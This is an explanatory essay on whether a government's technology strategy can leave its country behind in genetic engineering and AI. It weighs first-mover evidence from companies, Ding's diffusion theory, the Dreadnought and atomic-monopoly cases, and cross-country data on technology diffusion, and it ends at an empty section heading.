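# Can a government's technology strategy leave its country behind in a race for transformative technologies?

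## What does it mean for a country to be left behind, and who warns of it?

A government's technology strategy shapes which technologies its country has. It includes decisions about which research to fund or forbid, how to regulate products, what equipment to buy, what knowledge to share with allies and what to restrict rivals from buying. Politicians, officials, executives and futurists warn that a country could permanently lose its standing if a bad strategy causes it to miss a transformative technology. Such a technology could change a whole economy or society about as much as industrialisation did. The usual candidates are genetic engineering, treatments that extend life, and advanced artificial intelligence.

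Zoltan Istvan, a novelist who had just run for US president for the Transhumanist Party, gave one of the plainest versions of this warning in December 2016. Transhumanists want to use technology to take people beyond their natural limits. In his Motherboard article *Genetic Editing Could Cause the Next Cold War*, he imagined China editing its children's genes to make them more intelligent, which he thought possible within five to ten years. The United States would refuse to do the same under conservatives who believe that people should stay as God made them. Istvan expected "a conflict species-deep" to follow, with quarrels over jobs, borders and marriage between edited and unedited people.

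In that column, Istvan feared hostility more than decline. The libertarian magazine Reason summed up his worry as America being "left behind by countries that have fewer hangups", and Istvan himself soon moved toward that concern. In 2018 he told Dymek (2018), in *Zoltan Istvan*, that a generation of Chinese children with higher IQs than their American peers would be a "global security issue", and in Cato Unbound's *Becoming Transhuman* he extended the point to AI, arguing that secular China would not halt its science because American believers objected to it. The bioethicist G. Owen Schaefer had already described the dilemma for people who think enhancement is wrong, in The Conversation's *The future of genetic enhancement is not in the West*. They could refuse and fall behind, or enhance and bear the moral and physical costs.

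Istvan's remedies are in tension with his warning. He wanted America to take up gene editing and do it better than China. Failing that, he would reluctantly accept headsets and other devices that make people smarter without editing their genes. He rejected a worldwide ban, partly because he thought it would fail, since anyone could buy a biological testing kit for about $1,000 and amateurs would do the editing themselves. But a country could refuse gene editing and still keep up if headsets can substitute for it. Amateurs who would defeat a worldwide ban would presumably defeat an American one too.

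By 2025 this worry appeared in official documents. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the US Congress set up in 2022, warned in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) that unless the country acted swiftly within three years, it risked "a setback from which we may never recover". The Trump administration said in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In September 2026 Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, acknowledged that AI would have drawbacks but called being left behind "probably the biggest danger now", according to IANS's *Being left behind in AI poses biggest risk to countries* (2026).

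Some of the people who give the warning also gain from it. Palantir sells to governments and has won contracts worth up to $10 billion, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes OpenAI's argument that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. In *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, Liu and Widder (2026) describe a loop in which officials cite a race to justify spending and export restrictions, and others then cite those measures as proof of the race. They studied reactions to a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. American politicians called the release a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957, while Chinese state media celebrated it as the moment China took the lead. People who gain from the warning may still be right,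 but because of this loop, large budgets alone are poor evidence that a country is in danger of falling behind.

### Three meanings of "left behind"

Being left behind can mean at least three things. A country may grow richer more slowly than others. It may come to depend on other countries for something essential, such as a medicine or a type of computer chip. Or another government may be able to coerce it into changing its policy by threatening to withhold something or to attack.

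A fictional scenario in the biotechnology commission's report illustrates the last two. Researchers in Shanghai discover a drug that in effect ends cancer, and for years Americans buy it. Then a crisis breaks out over Taiwan, the Chinese government cuts off the supply, and crowds in American cities demand that Washington abandon the island. While Americans could buy the drug, the United States was dependent on China, but its patients were better off than if nobody had invented it. The harm came when China used that dependence against the United States. This could happen even if America had not grown any poorer. Conversely, a country with slow growth but its own food, energy and nuclear weapons might be quite hard to coerce.

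A country that grows more slowly than others can become poorer relative to them even as its own income rises in absolute terms. Suppose countries A and B have equal populations and an income of $20,000 per person, and B adopts a technology that A refuses. Over thirty years, A grows at about 2.3% a year and doubles its income per person to $40,000, while B grows at about 8% a year and reaches $200,000.

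A has lost nothing in absolute terms, since its average citizen can buy twice as much as before. It has lost relative to B, because the two began with equal incomes and A now has a fifth of B's. An absolute loss would require A's income to fall below $20,000, perhaps because B stopped selling it something that A's factories could not replace. A's loss can also be measured against what it could have had. If the technology would have raised A's income to $100,000, refusing it cost each citizen $60,000 a year by the end. A's government should care most about this forgone income when it looks back on its strategy, but it is also the hardest loss to measure, because nobody can observe what A would have earned if it had accepted the technology.

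How much a purely relative loss matters depends on what the two countries spend their money on. If each spends 3% of its income on its armed forces, both start at $600 per person. Thirty years later, A spends $1,200 and B spends $6,000, so B outspends A five to one even though A has doubled its spending. A is at a similar disadvantage when the two bid for things in short supply, such as oil or scientists willing to move. For goods that producers can make more of, B's wealth does A little harm and may help it, because B is now a rich customer and a source of inventions.

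The gap isn't necessarily permanent, either. If B stopped growing, A could close the gap in about 70 years at its own pace, or in about 21 years at B's old pace.

### Frontier, diffusion and first-mover advantage

The frontier is the most advanced level of a technology that anyone has reached at a given time. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from where it originated to other users and countries. Diffusion has two parts. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first use in a given country, and the intensity of use is how widely the country uses it after that. A country can have a short lag and still do badly if only a few firms or hospitals adopt the technology.

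*Global Trends 2040*, a forecast from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, predicted that technology applications would often be available for rapid adoption in nearly every region, so even developing countries could use the latest advances. But it also said that product cycles were shrinking from decades to years. Leaders in a technology might therefore exploit it before others had started, and countries rushing to catch up might bet on the wrong version and risk "falling hopelessly behind".

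A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, improves many sectors and leads to further inventions, so much of its benefit goes to people who had no part in creating it. AI is a strong candidate to be one. Gene editing that prevents a single inherited disease is not, but edits that reliably raised intelligence, if they ever became possible, might have similarly broad effects.

Leading in a transformative technology and benefiting from it are separate achievements. The US AI plan says that growth and jobs come from the uses of technology. Karp made the same distinction when he said the United States had an enormous advantage in producing AI, but suggested that Japan, South Korea and China might face less political resistance to adopting it.

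A first-mover advantage is a benefit that comes from being first and that later entrants cannot fully obtain. A country that leads because it has more engineers has a different kind of advantage, since it would probably lead even if it started later. Being first is itself an advantage when, for example, the early entrant sets a standard that everyone else must follow, or when each new user makes a product more valuable to the next. The White House's *AI Action Plan* website says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". The Harvard economist Jason Furman doubts that AI products gain value from additional users in this way. He told Sweet (2026), in *Who’ll win AI race?*, that people had to be on Facebook because their friends were, whereas one person can use ChatGPT and another Claude with no trouble, and switching between them is fairly easy.

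### The four premises

For a government's strategy to leave its country behind in the sense that Istvan, the commission and Karp have in mind, four things have to be true:

1. The technology gives a large advantage.
2. The advantage lasts.
3. Government strategy decides who gets the technology in time.
4. Being behind does harm.

Evidence for a large advantage would be that countries with the technology are clearly richer, healthier or militarily stronger than otherwise similar countries without it. The premise looks weaker if the gains are small, or if most of them go to whoever buys the product, wherever its inventor lives. Furman gives a reason to doubt that the very best AI models bring a large advantage. He compares them to ever-faster cars, where the difference between 100 and 500 miles an hour matters to racing drivers but to hardly anyone else.

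Historical evidence can help answer whether an advantage lasts. Cases in which a leader stayed ahead for decades because it started early would support the premise that it does, as would evidence that the cost of entry rises as the leader advances. Cases in which rivals quickly copied the leader, stole its designs, or started late and overtook it would count against the premise. However, even a short lead can have permanent effects if the leader immediately uses it to do something irreversible, such as disarming its rival.

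The third premise gets less attention than it deserves. Evidence for it would include similar countries that chose opposite policies and then diverged, or a country that recovered after lifting a ban. A correlation between good policy and good results is not enough, since rich, well-run countries tend to have both. Evidence against it would include bans that firms and patients easily evaded, and well-designed programmes that failed because the country lacked capital, skills or a large enough market. Istvan's example of amateurs with $1,000 kits also counts against the premise, although he was arguing for it.

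Good evidence that being left behind harms a country would be cases where countries became poorer in absolute terms, lost wars, or gave in to a supplier's threats because they lacked a technology. Countries that live well on technology they buy from abroad are evidence against such harm. The three meanings of "left behind" matter here because we can learn little about a country's exposure to coercion from evidence of slower growth.

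The warning depends on all four premises being true, so it is less likely to be right than it sounds. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance and treated them as independent would give all four together only a 24% chance. That person's true figure would probably be higher, because the premises are linked. For example, a very large advantage is more likely to last and more likely to hurt those without it. Even a modest probability may justify a good deal of effort if the loss would be permanent.

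### Whether there is a finish line

Calling the contest a race adds to the four premises the assumption that it has an end point, where the order of arrival decides who has won. It is hard to say where that point would be in genetic engineering or life extension. A treatment that adds five years of life leaves room for one that adds ten, and the country that gets a treatment second still has it. NSCEB nevertheless predicts a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology, after which a late United States would never catch up. Its own comparisons suggest that latecomers can catch up. The commissioners recall that the United States was slow to see how aircraft would change warfare but later came to dominate the skies. In May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, the AI company Anthropic cited estimates in *2028* (2026) that American systems were at least several months ahead of the best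 Chinese ones, a lead that is hardly too large to close.

The case for a finish line is stronger in AI, though opinion is sharply divided. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that whoever leads on superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, will have a decisive military advantage. Nick Bostrom calls the extreme case, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world, a decisive strategic advantage. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, describe an economic counterpart, in which a leader in artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do) reinvests its gains until rivals can no longer catch up.

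An analysis on the security and law site Lawfare takes the opposite view. Digital technologies are easy to copy, so a temporary lead brings "only minimal rewards", and a country could win a military race for good only by conquering or permanently crippling the loser. A sceptic writing for Australia's Lowy Institute notes that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Anthropic takes a middle position, rejecting the idea of a finish line but holding that a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous", which is a claim about the first two premises.

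A race also needs more than one competitor. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Anthropic thinks Beijing is highly motivated to lead, and cites the tens of billions of dollars that the Chinese government has put into AI and chips. That spending could be part of a race for the frontier, but it is also consistent with a government that mainly wants AI used throughout its economy, which Anthropic notes is a high priority of Beijing's AI+ Initiative.

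## Has being first with a technology given countries a lasting advantage?

Most of the careful evidence on early leads concerns companies, because there are hundreds of cases to study, compared with only a handful among the great powers. The usual starting point is *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), a review of existing research by the American business professors Lieberman and Montgomery. They identified three ways a company can gain by entering a market first. First, its costs fall as it learns from producing more, and it may win the important patents. Second, it can acquire scarce assets, such as ore deposits or good sites, before anyone else wants them. Third, its customers may find it expensive to switch, for instance because they have trained their staff on its product. They later added network effects, which keep people on Facebook, for example, because their friends use it.

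Followers also have advantages. They can copy the pioneer's work, enter a market that the pioneer has already paid to create, and wait to see which design customers settle on. If a better technology comes along, they can start with it, while the pioneer hesitates to scrap its factories or undercut its own product.

Copying a technology often costs less than inventing it. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites the economist Edwin Mansfield's finding that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of the pioneer's cost. Within four years of launch, they had duplicated 60% of the patented innovations he studied. Competitors also enter sooner than they once did, with the average wait across 46 major new products falling from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

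### How pioneering companies fared

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, tried to find out which set of advantages is stronger. They reconstructed the histories of 50 types of product, from chewing gum to fax machines, using books and articles, preferably ones written close to the events. They could identify the first company to sell the product in 36 of the 50 cases; some products, such as soap and flour, were too old. Of those 36 pioneers, 47% had failed, meaning their brand had disappeared from that market. The pioneers' average market share was 10%, counting the failures as zero, and only four still led. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years.

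Earlier studies had found that pioneers held about 30% of their markets. Many of those studies used PIMS, a large survey that covered only surviving businesses, so pioneers that had failed were left out of the average. PIMS also relied on managers to report whether their own business was "one of the pioneers", and 52% said it was, including managers of directly competing businesses. When Golder and Tellis dropped the failed pioneers from their own sample, the average share rose from 10% to 19%, which accounts for about half of the gap between their result and the earlier 30%. They attribute most of the rest to managers of successful followers who remembered their businesses as pioneers.

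Golder and Tellis count Xerox as a follower because 3M was selling copying machines nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that Xerox pioneered copying onto plain paper, which they regard as a separate market. Golder and Tellis had already argued that if each successful company gets its own market, nothing could count as evidence against a pioneer advantage. Both sides have a point, but reclassifying one case out of 36 would change the failure rate by at most about three percentage points.

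The advice that Golder and Tellis draw from their data has a more serious problem. They compare pioneers with "early leaders", which entered 13 years later on average, held 28% of their markets and failed only 8% of the time. This comparison overstates the case for waiting because they define an early leader as the company with the largest share while the market is first growing quickly. The group therefore contains only companies that had already succeeded, and leaves out followers that entered at the same time and did not succeed. The study is good evidence that pioneers often lose, but weak evidence about a typical follower's odds.

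Market share can also be a misleading measure of success, since the first company to enter has the whole market for a while, however badly it does later. A 1997 study that did not rely on market share and avoided some other doubtful methods found no advantage for pioneers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*. Research on profits suggests that pioneers earn more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. Those early profits may be well worth having for a company, but the later reversal counts against the claim that latecomers stay behind permanently.

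Leads last longer in some markets than in others. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage*, a study of 36 product categories, found that pioneers failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. European mobile phone companies that had pioneered second-generation networks lost their advantage in market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Samsung, by contrast, stayed ahead through successive generations of memory chips by investing the high early profits from each generation in the next. But Samsung already had strong technical skills when it became a pioneer, so it is hard to tell how much of its success came from its timing. Looking back in 2026, Lieberman concluded that being first is better only "in some circumstances".

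A country is less exposed to these failures than a company, because it can keep its lead when one of its other companies overtakes the pioneer. The American company MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, and IBM, also American, soon took the market from it. Chux sold the first disposable nappies and lost to Pampers, another American brand. In other cases the lead went abroad, as when Sharp of Japan overtook Xerox in fax machines and Nintendo overtook Magnavox in video games. So a country can do well without being first if it has companies that are good at following.

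### Leading sectors and Ding's alternative

Many scholars of international relations have nevertheless thought that being first matters a great deal. According to leading-sector theory, a few new industries in each era grow much faster than the rest of the economy, such as cotton textiles in the early nineteenth century and chemicals and electronics later. The country that dominates innovation in those industries earns exceptional profits, which it can spend on further growth and on its armed forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes a summary by the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who wrote that great powers had reached the top "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

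Evidence on companies suggests that the monopoly profits from being first may not last. If rivals can copy most inventions within four years, a country would have to keep inventing to go on earning those profits.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, proposed a different explanation in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks the countries that rose were those that spread general-purpose technologies most widely, whether or not they had invented them. The benefits of such a technology take decades to arrive, because each industry has to work out how to use it, and by then the inventor's head start has mostly gone. In the meantime, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to a brewery or a shoe factory, and a few brilliant scientists can't replace them. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce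 these engineers "skill infrastructure".

Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. The summary below roughly follows the account in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding.

In the first industrial revolution, Britain pulled ahead by spreading machinery across many trades. Its mechanics' institutes held evening lectures for working people, and its trade associations put engineers in touch with scientists and entrepreneurs. Under leading-sector theory, Britain's lead would instead have come from a few industries such as cotton.

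In the second, in the late nineteenth century, the United States became the leading economy, even though Germany had the most celebrated chemists and dominated the chemical industry. American manufacturers had adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries, and American engineers were good at applying basic chemical processes outside the chemical industry.

The third revolution was in computing. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) describes how American policymakers in the 1980s feared that Japan would overtake the United States through its strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors. By the early 1990s, Japan's output per person had reached about 85% of the American level, and its total output about 71%. But computers spread further and faster through American businesses, especially in services, and the United States had a productivity boom in the 1990s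 while Japan fell further behind.

Germany and Japan are the most useful of these cases, because leading-sector theory predicted that they would take over and they did not. Britain is less useful because it excelled at both inventing and using machines, so either theory could explain its success.

Ding also ran a statistical test on a larger group of countries and found that those that trained software engineers more widely also made more use of computers. This supports his claim that skills lead to widespread use, although countries with good universities also tend to have other things that help computers spread, such as capital and competent government, and a statistical study can only partly account for these. The test doesn't address his other claim, that widespread use leads to economic leadership among the great powers. His only evidence for that is the three revolutions.

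### Objections to Ding's theory

David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks the simpler explanation for Japan is that it had too few people to match the American economy and that its governments avoided needed reforms after 1990. Its economy grew by about 1% a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3%, it would have reached about $11 trillion, close to the size of China's in 2019. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real, given how close it came to the United States in both output per person and total output. Kang also overstates the population gap, putting Japan at about a third of the American population when it was closer to half. But his point about reform is harder to dismiss. A country with timid governments and protected companies would probably be slow both to adopt computers and to grow. In that case, the slow spread of computers may be more a result of Japan's trouble than its cause.

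Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen make the related complaint that Ding does not specify in advance which schools and institutions will spread a technology well. This risks treating whatever institutions the successful countries had as the right kind. Ding concedes that the form of these institutions has changed over time, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but maintains that their function has not. This is a fair answer about history, but it gives a government little guidance on what to build next.

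Drezner finds the history persuasive but doubts that a government could act on it. Officials would have to recognise a general-purpose technology before it had spread, and then invest for decades before seeing results. He also says the book leaves out almost all politics, although the spread of any such technology creates losers who will resist it. Wei and Solingen similarly want more attention to governments that deliberately block a technology, citing American efforts to hold back renewable energy.

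Ding claims less than some readers suppose. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that his book was not a complete account of Britain's rise. In it, he examines how technology drove that rise, if it did.

Even with these reservations, Ding's cases count against the view that the country that invents a technology will keep the benefits. They count much less against the warning about being left behind. American economic leadership has lasted for more than a century, so on Ding's account an advantage that comes from using a technology can be very durable. A government may therefore lose little by letting foreigners make the breakthroughs if it allows its own firms and hospitals to adopt them. It could lose a great deal by forbidding their use, as Istvan feared the United States would do with gene editing, even if its own scientists made the discovery.

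### Who can copy a new weapon?

Being first could matter more in military technology. A country can take its time adopting a foreign invention that would make it richer, but it may not have time to catch up when it faces a superior weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz gives the most developed theory of this in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that two factors determine who can adopt a military innovation, and therefore how long the first country keeps its advantage.

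A country's ability to adopt a military innovation depends on money and on how much its armed forces must reorganise. An innovation is harder to adopt if each unit is expensive, and easier if civilians buy the same technology and so share the cost of developing it. Some weapons fit into an existing force, while others require it to promote different people, rewrite its doctrine and give up things it is proud of. An expensive weapon that needs little reorganisation should spread quickly among rich powers and hardly at all beyond them. When an innovation requires major reorganisation, even rich powers may fail to adopt it, and the countries that succeed can stay ahead for much longer. The rest have to find an ally that has the weapon or find a way to counter it.

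Aircraft carriers show the importance of organisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, HMS Argus, in 1918. But by the early 1940s, the American and Japanese navies were far better at using carriers in large groups to attack other fleets. Britain had the technology but had fallen behind in aircraft and in learning how to fight with them.

### HMS Dreadnought

HMS Dreadnought, which entered service in December 1906, is a good test of what a country gains from a lead in weapons. Earlier battleships carried a mixture of large and medium guns, but Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns, and its turbine engines made it faster than any other battleship. It was so superior that people soon classed all older battleships as "pre-dreadnoughts".

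Horowitz's two factors suggest that the British lead should have been short, at least over other rich countries. The ship was very expensive, but a navy that already ran a battle fleet could adopt it without major reorganisation. The lead was indeed short. Germany began building its first equivalent, the Nassau, in July 1907 and had it in service by October 1909, less than three years after Dreadnought. The United States followed a few months later.

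Britain gained very little from those three years. It fought no major naval war during them, and it did not use the new ships to force Germany to stop building. The ship also hurt Britain by making older battleships obsolete, because the Royal Navy had a large lead in them. Germany now had a chance to compete from a more even start.

Building Dreadnought first gave Britain little lasting advantage, but waiting could have left it worse off. The United States had approved ships with only large main guns before work on Dreadnought began, and Japan had started a battleship that its designers originally meant to arm the same way, so another country would have built one if Britain had not. Britain's fleet might then have been obsolete for a few years, a frightening prospect for an island that depended on imported food.

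Britain stayed ahead of Germany at sea, but this had little to do with launching the first dreadnought battleship. Britain had more shipyards and was willing to pay for more ships. Germany had to support a huge army as well as its navy, and it had to widen the Kiel Canal, which was too small for the new battleships. It finished that work only in the summer of 1914. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, Britain had 28 dreadnoughts and Germany had 16. If Germany had launched the first dreadnought and both countries had then built at the same rates, the numbers at Jutland would probably have been similar.

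### The American atomic monopoly

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted about four years, though few leads in military technology have looked more decisive. It began with the test in New Mexico in July 1945 and ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. American intelligence analysts had thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

The Soviet programme benefited from nearly everything that helps a follower in business. Its scientists knew that a bomb was possible, which had been the greatest uncertainty for the Americans. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies gave them details of the American design, and the first Soviet bomb closely copied the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Cost was less of an obstacle than Horowitz's theory might suggest, because Stalin was willing to give the project whatever it needed, even though the Soviet Union was poor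 and devastated by the war.

During those four years, the United States got less out of its monopoly than one might expect. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, although historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. There is little evidence that the monopoly helped against the Soviet Union. Stalin rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and tightened his grip on Eastern Europe. In June 1948, while the United States was still the only country with the bomb, he blockaded the western sectors of Berlin. The Americans moved B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but those particular aircraft could not carry atomic bombs, and an airlift of food and coal saved the city. The monopoly may have deterred Stalin from something worse, such as an attack on Western Europe, but nobody can show that he would otherwise have tried it.

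The results were modest partly because the American atomic monopoly was weaker than it looked. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and crews needed days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon estimated the effect of dropping 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to cause millions of casualties and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30% to 40%, but not to make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning much of Europe.

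American restraint was another reason. Some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested using the monopoly while it lasted to force the Soviet Union to accept international control. President Truman did not try it. A more ruthless government might have built bombs faster and issued an ultimatum, and it is hard to say what would have happened. The case is fairly strong evidence that even a closely guarded secret leaks within a few years. It is much weaker evidence that a short lead can't have permanent effects, because the United States never really tried to make its advantage permanent.

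### Where being first in AI might matter

Horowitz applied his theory to AI in 2018. He argued that if militaries used systems much like those companies sell to the public, AI would spread quickly between countries and early leads would be short-lived. Systems that only a military had reason to build, he argued, would be harder to copy.

Furman reaches a similar conclusion from economics. He told Sweet that being able to make the very best model should matter in two ways. In cybersecurity and military espionage, he thinks, "the second best just may not work". He also said that where the leading companies are located affects whose citizens grow rich from owning their shares. For other uses, he compares better models to ever-faster cars and expects a shrinking group to need the best, including some scientists at the edge of their fields. He also assumes that China and the United States will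 learn from each other's discoveries.

Investors seem to be betting that a single company will take most of the AI market, as Google did in search. Furman notes that AI companies' valuations and spending are what one would expect in that case, but he considers the outcome far from certain. The record of pioneering companies gives his doubt some support, as Google itself entered the search market late.

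Furman's exception for security is a large one, though, because the advantage there could be greatest in the first few months. A government whose AI finds a flaw in a rival's networks can exploit the flaw before the rival has a system good enough to find and repair it. In 1946 the United States needed more bombs before it could do much with its lead, and making them took years. But copying an AI system takes almost no time, so a country with a short lead might be able to use its system on a large scale at once if it had enough chips. Furman's argument also depends on rivals copying advances about as fast as the leader makes them, which they might not be able to do if AI greatly accelerated the leader's research.

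## How fast do countries that start late catch up, and what does the delay cost them?

Most countries have never come close to leading in a transformative technology. They got steam engines, telephones and tractors from abroad, often decades after their invention. The inventions of the Industrial Revolution spread around the world, but the relative income gap between Britain and Mali still grew. In 1800 Britain's income per person was about five times that of the region that is now Mali. Today it is about 25 times Mali's, according to ChatGDP, a blog about economic growth.

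Historians call the widening gap between the West and the rest of the world the Great Divergence. The White House has since borrowed the name in a paper on whether AI could open a similar gap.

### Arrival and use

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated how much of the Great Divergence came from the slow spread of technology. They followed 25 technologies, from spinning spindles to the internet, across 139 countries over two centuries. They estimated separately how late each technology reached each country and how intensively it was used there.

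Their method relies on the shape of the curve that a new technology follows as it spreads. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, the number of telephone lines relative to the size of a country's economy climbs steeply at first and then bends towards a steady slope. The curves of different countries have much the same shape, but the curve is further to the right for a country that started later and lower for one that uses telephones less.

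So they took the shape of the curve from the countries with the longest records, mainly the United States, Britain and France, and moved it until it fitted each of the others. How far right they moved it gave the adoption lag, and how far it sat below the average of 17 rich "Western" countries gave the intensity of use. The bend in the curve distinguishes a late start from low use. If a country has few telephones and its curve is still bending sharply, it probably started recently. If the curve is no longer bending sharply, the country started long ago and uses few telephones. This only works with data from the early years, and about a third of the estimates were too imprecise or implausible to use.

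The adoption lag averaged 42 years, but it fell from 130 years for spindles to six for the internet. Lags shrank faster in poor countries than in rich ones. The rest of the world got a technology invented in 1820 about 42 years after the West did, while the trend lines imply a gap of three or four years for one invented in 1983.

The gap in intensity of use, by contrast, widened. Non-Western countries used a technology from 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and the trend implies roughly 24% for one from 1983. The decline may have been a single drop around 1860, which would produce a roughly similar pattern, but a steady decline fits the data better.

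Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth to estimate their effect on incomes. The average Western income was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Technology alone produced about 75% of this widening in the model. Late arrival and low use contributed about equally in the nineteenth century, but low use caused all of the widening from technology in the twentieth, when shrinking lags were helping poor countries catch up. If those countries' intensity of use had not fallen behind, the income gap in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

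A delay also led to a much larger income gap once growth at the frontier sped up. Before the Industrial Revolution, output per person at the frontier grew by about 0.2% a year, so a country 42 years behind was only about 8% poorer than the leader. At the modern rate of 2% a year, the same delay leaves a country with less than half the leader's income.

Weak schools, bad roads or civil war could hold back both technology and income, so the 75% figure doesn't measure the cost of bad technology policy. Comin and Mestieri did not try to explain why poor countries use technology less. They allowed for the fact that richer people buy more telephones, but that removes only part of the problem.

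Their grouping of countries also makes catching up look rarer than it was, because the 17 "Western" countries include Japan, one of the most successful latecomers. Japan was far behind in 1820 and is in the group because it later succeeded.

### Has the gap in use started to close?

Three economists at WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, have updated these estimates. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) added electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network, bringing the total to 31 technologies. They found that the lag averages 41 years and that developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. Both figures are close to the earlier ones.

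The gap between developing and advanced economies in how intensively they use a technology seems to be closing for technologies invented since 1990. Among older technologies, developing economies' intensity of use relative to advanced economies was about 0.3% lower for each year later the technology was invented. Among newer ones, it was about 1.2% higher for each year. For 4G, developing economies' intensity of use was 135% of the advanced economies' level.

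This is weaker evidence of catching up than it sounds. The only technologies in the data that were invented after 1990 are the 2G, 3G and 4G networks, and Fink and colleagues measured these by how many people live within reach of a signal, so a farmer who lives near a mast but cannot afford a phone counts as covered. On measures of devices or users, such as those for mobile phones and the internet, developing economies still score less than half the level of advanced economies.

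For a government worried about being left behind, how far its country trails others in using a technology probably matters more than when the technology first arrives. This fits Jeffrey Ding's view that countries rise by spreading technologies widely.

### Can a technological lead last for centuries?

Comin, Easterly and Gong (2010) looked for the effects of much older differences in technology. They recorded which technologies people had in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500 in the territory of each modern country. The list for 1500 had 24 items, including paper, steel, ploughs, muskets and ships able to cross an ocean. They gave each country a score between 0 and 1 and compared it with the country's income per person in 2002.

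Countries' technology scores for 1500 explained 18% of the variation in modern income. Scoring each country by where its present population's ancestors lived in 1500 raised the figure to 50%. The adjustment matters most for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, whose territories had few of these technologies in 1500 but whose settlers came mostly from places that had many. With this adjustment, the technology gap between Western Europe and sub-Saharan Africa in 1500 is associated with 78% of the present gap in log income between them.

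Comin and colleagues suggest that old technologies make new ones easier to adopt. Medieval clockmakers, for example, developed skills that later helped people build precise factory machinery. But they do not claim to have proved that the technology of 1500 caused modern wealth, because something else that lasted as long, such as better institutions, could have caused both.

William Thompson and Kentaro Sakuwa object that 1500 is a convenient year to choose. A third of the items listed are military, and several concern ships and guns, just as Europeans were beginning to sail the oceans with cannon. A century earlier, only China had ships with guns. In *Another, Simpler Look* (2015), they compare eight regions at 16 dates over ten thousand years and find that the rankings hold for a while and then change. China had a perfect technology score in AD 0 but was far behind Western Europe by the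 late twentieth century. Their own data are rough, since nobody really knows what people earned in the year 1000, but the largest changes in rank are too big to be measurement errors.

The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed the study for EconLog, pointed out that its title, *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?*, suggests a conclusion that the data do not support. Once the researchers allowed for geography, technology in 1000 BC and AD 0 no longer predicted modern income, and the effect of technology in 1500 remained but was much smaller. He also stressed that countries at the bottom of even a permanent ranking would not have to stay poor, because nearly all countries have become richer over the past two centuries.

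In a later post for Econlib (2016), Caplan described a test of a closely related study, which had used the age of states and of farming in place of technology. Weighting countries by population made the benefit of an early start disappear, and in some versions turned it into a disadvantage. China and India had old civilisations but were still poor, while the United States was young and rich. The test is a fair warning about results that depend on dozens of small countries. But one of his readers replied that weighting by population nearly reduces the data to two points, China and India. The result also depends on the date, since China has grown much richer since 2000.

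The link between 1500 and today may also be a statistical accident, because neighbouring countries tend to resemble each other in almost everything, which can make unrelated variables look connected. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, simulated pairs of unrelated variables with realistic geographical patterns, and 38% of them passed a standard significance test that about 5% should pass. They then re-examined 30 studies linking the distant past to the present. With better methods, only two kept a result that was significant at the 5% level. The link between 1500 and today does hold within continents, so differences between continents can't be its only source, but neighbours within a continent resemble each other too.

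An early lead may well help a country for centuries, though it is hard to tell how much, and some countries have overcome a late start within decades. Angus Maddison's historical income estimates, which Thompson and Sakuwa use, put Japan's income per person at 42% of Western Europe's in 1950 and level with it by 1973.

### The advantages of backwardness

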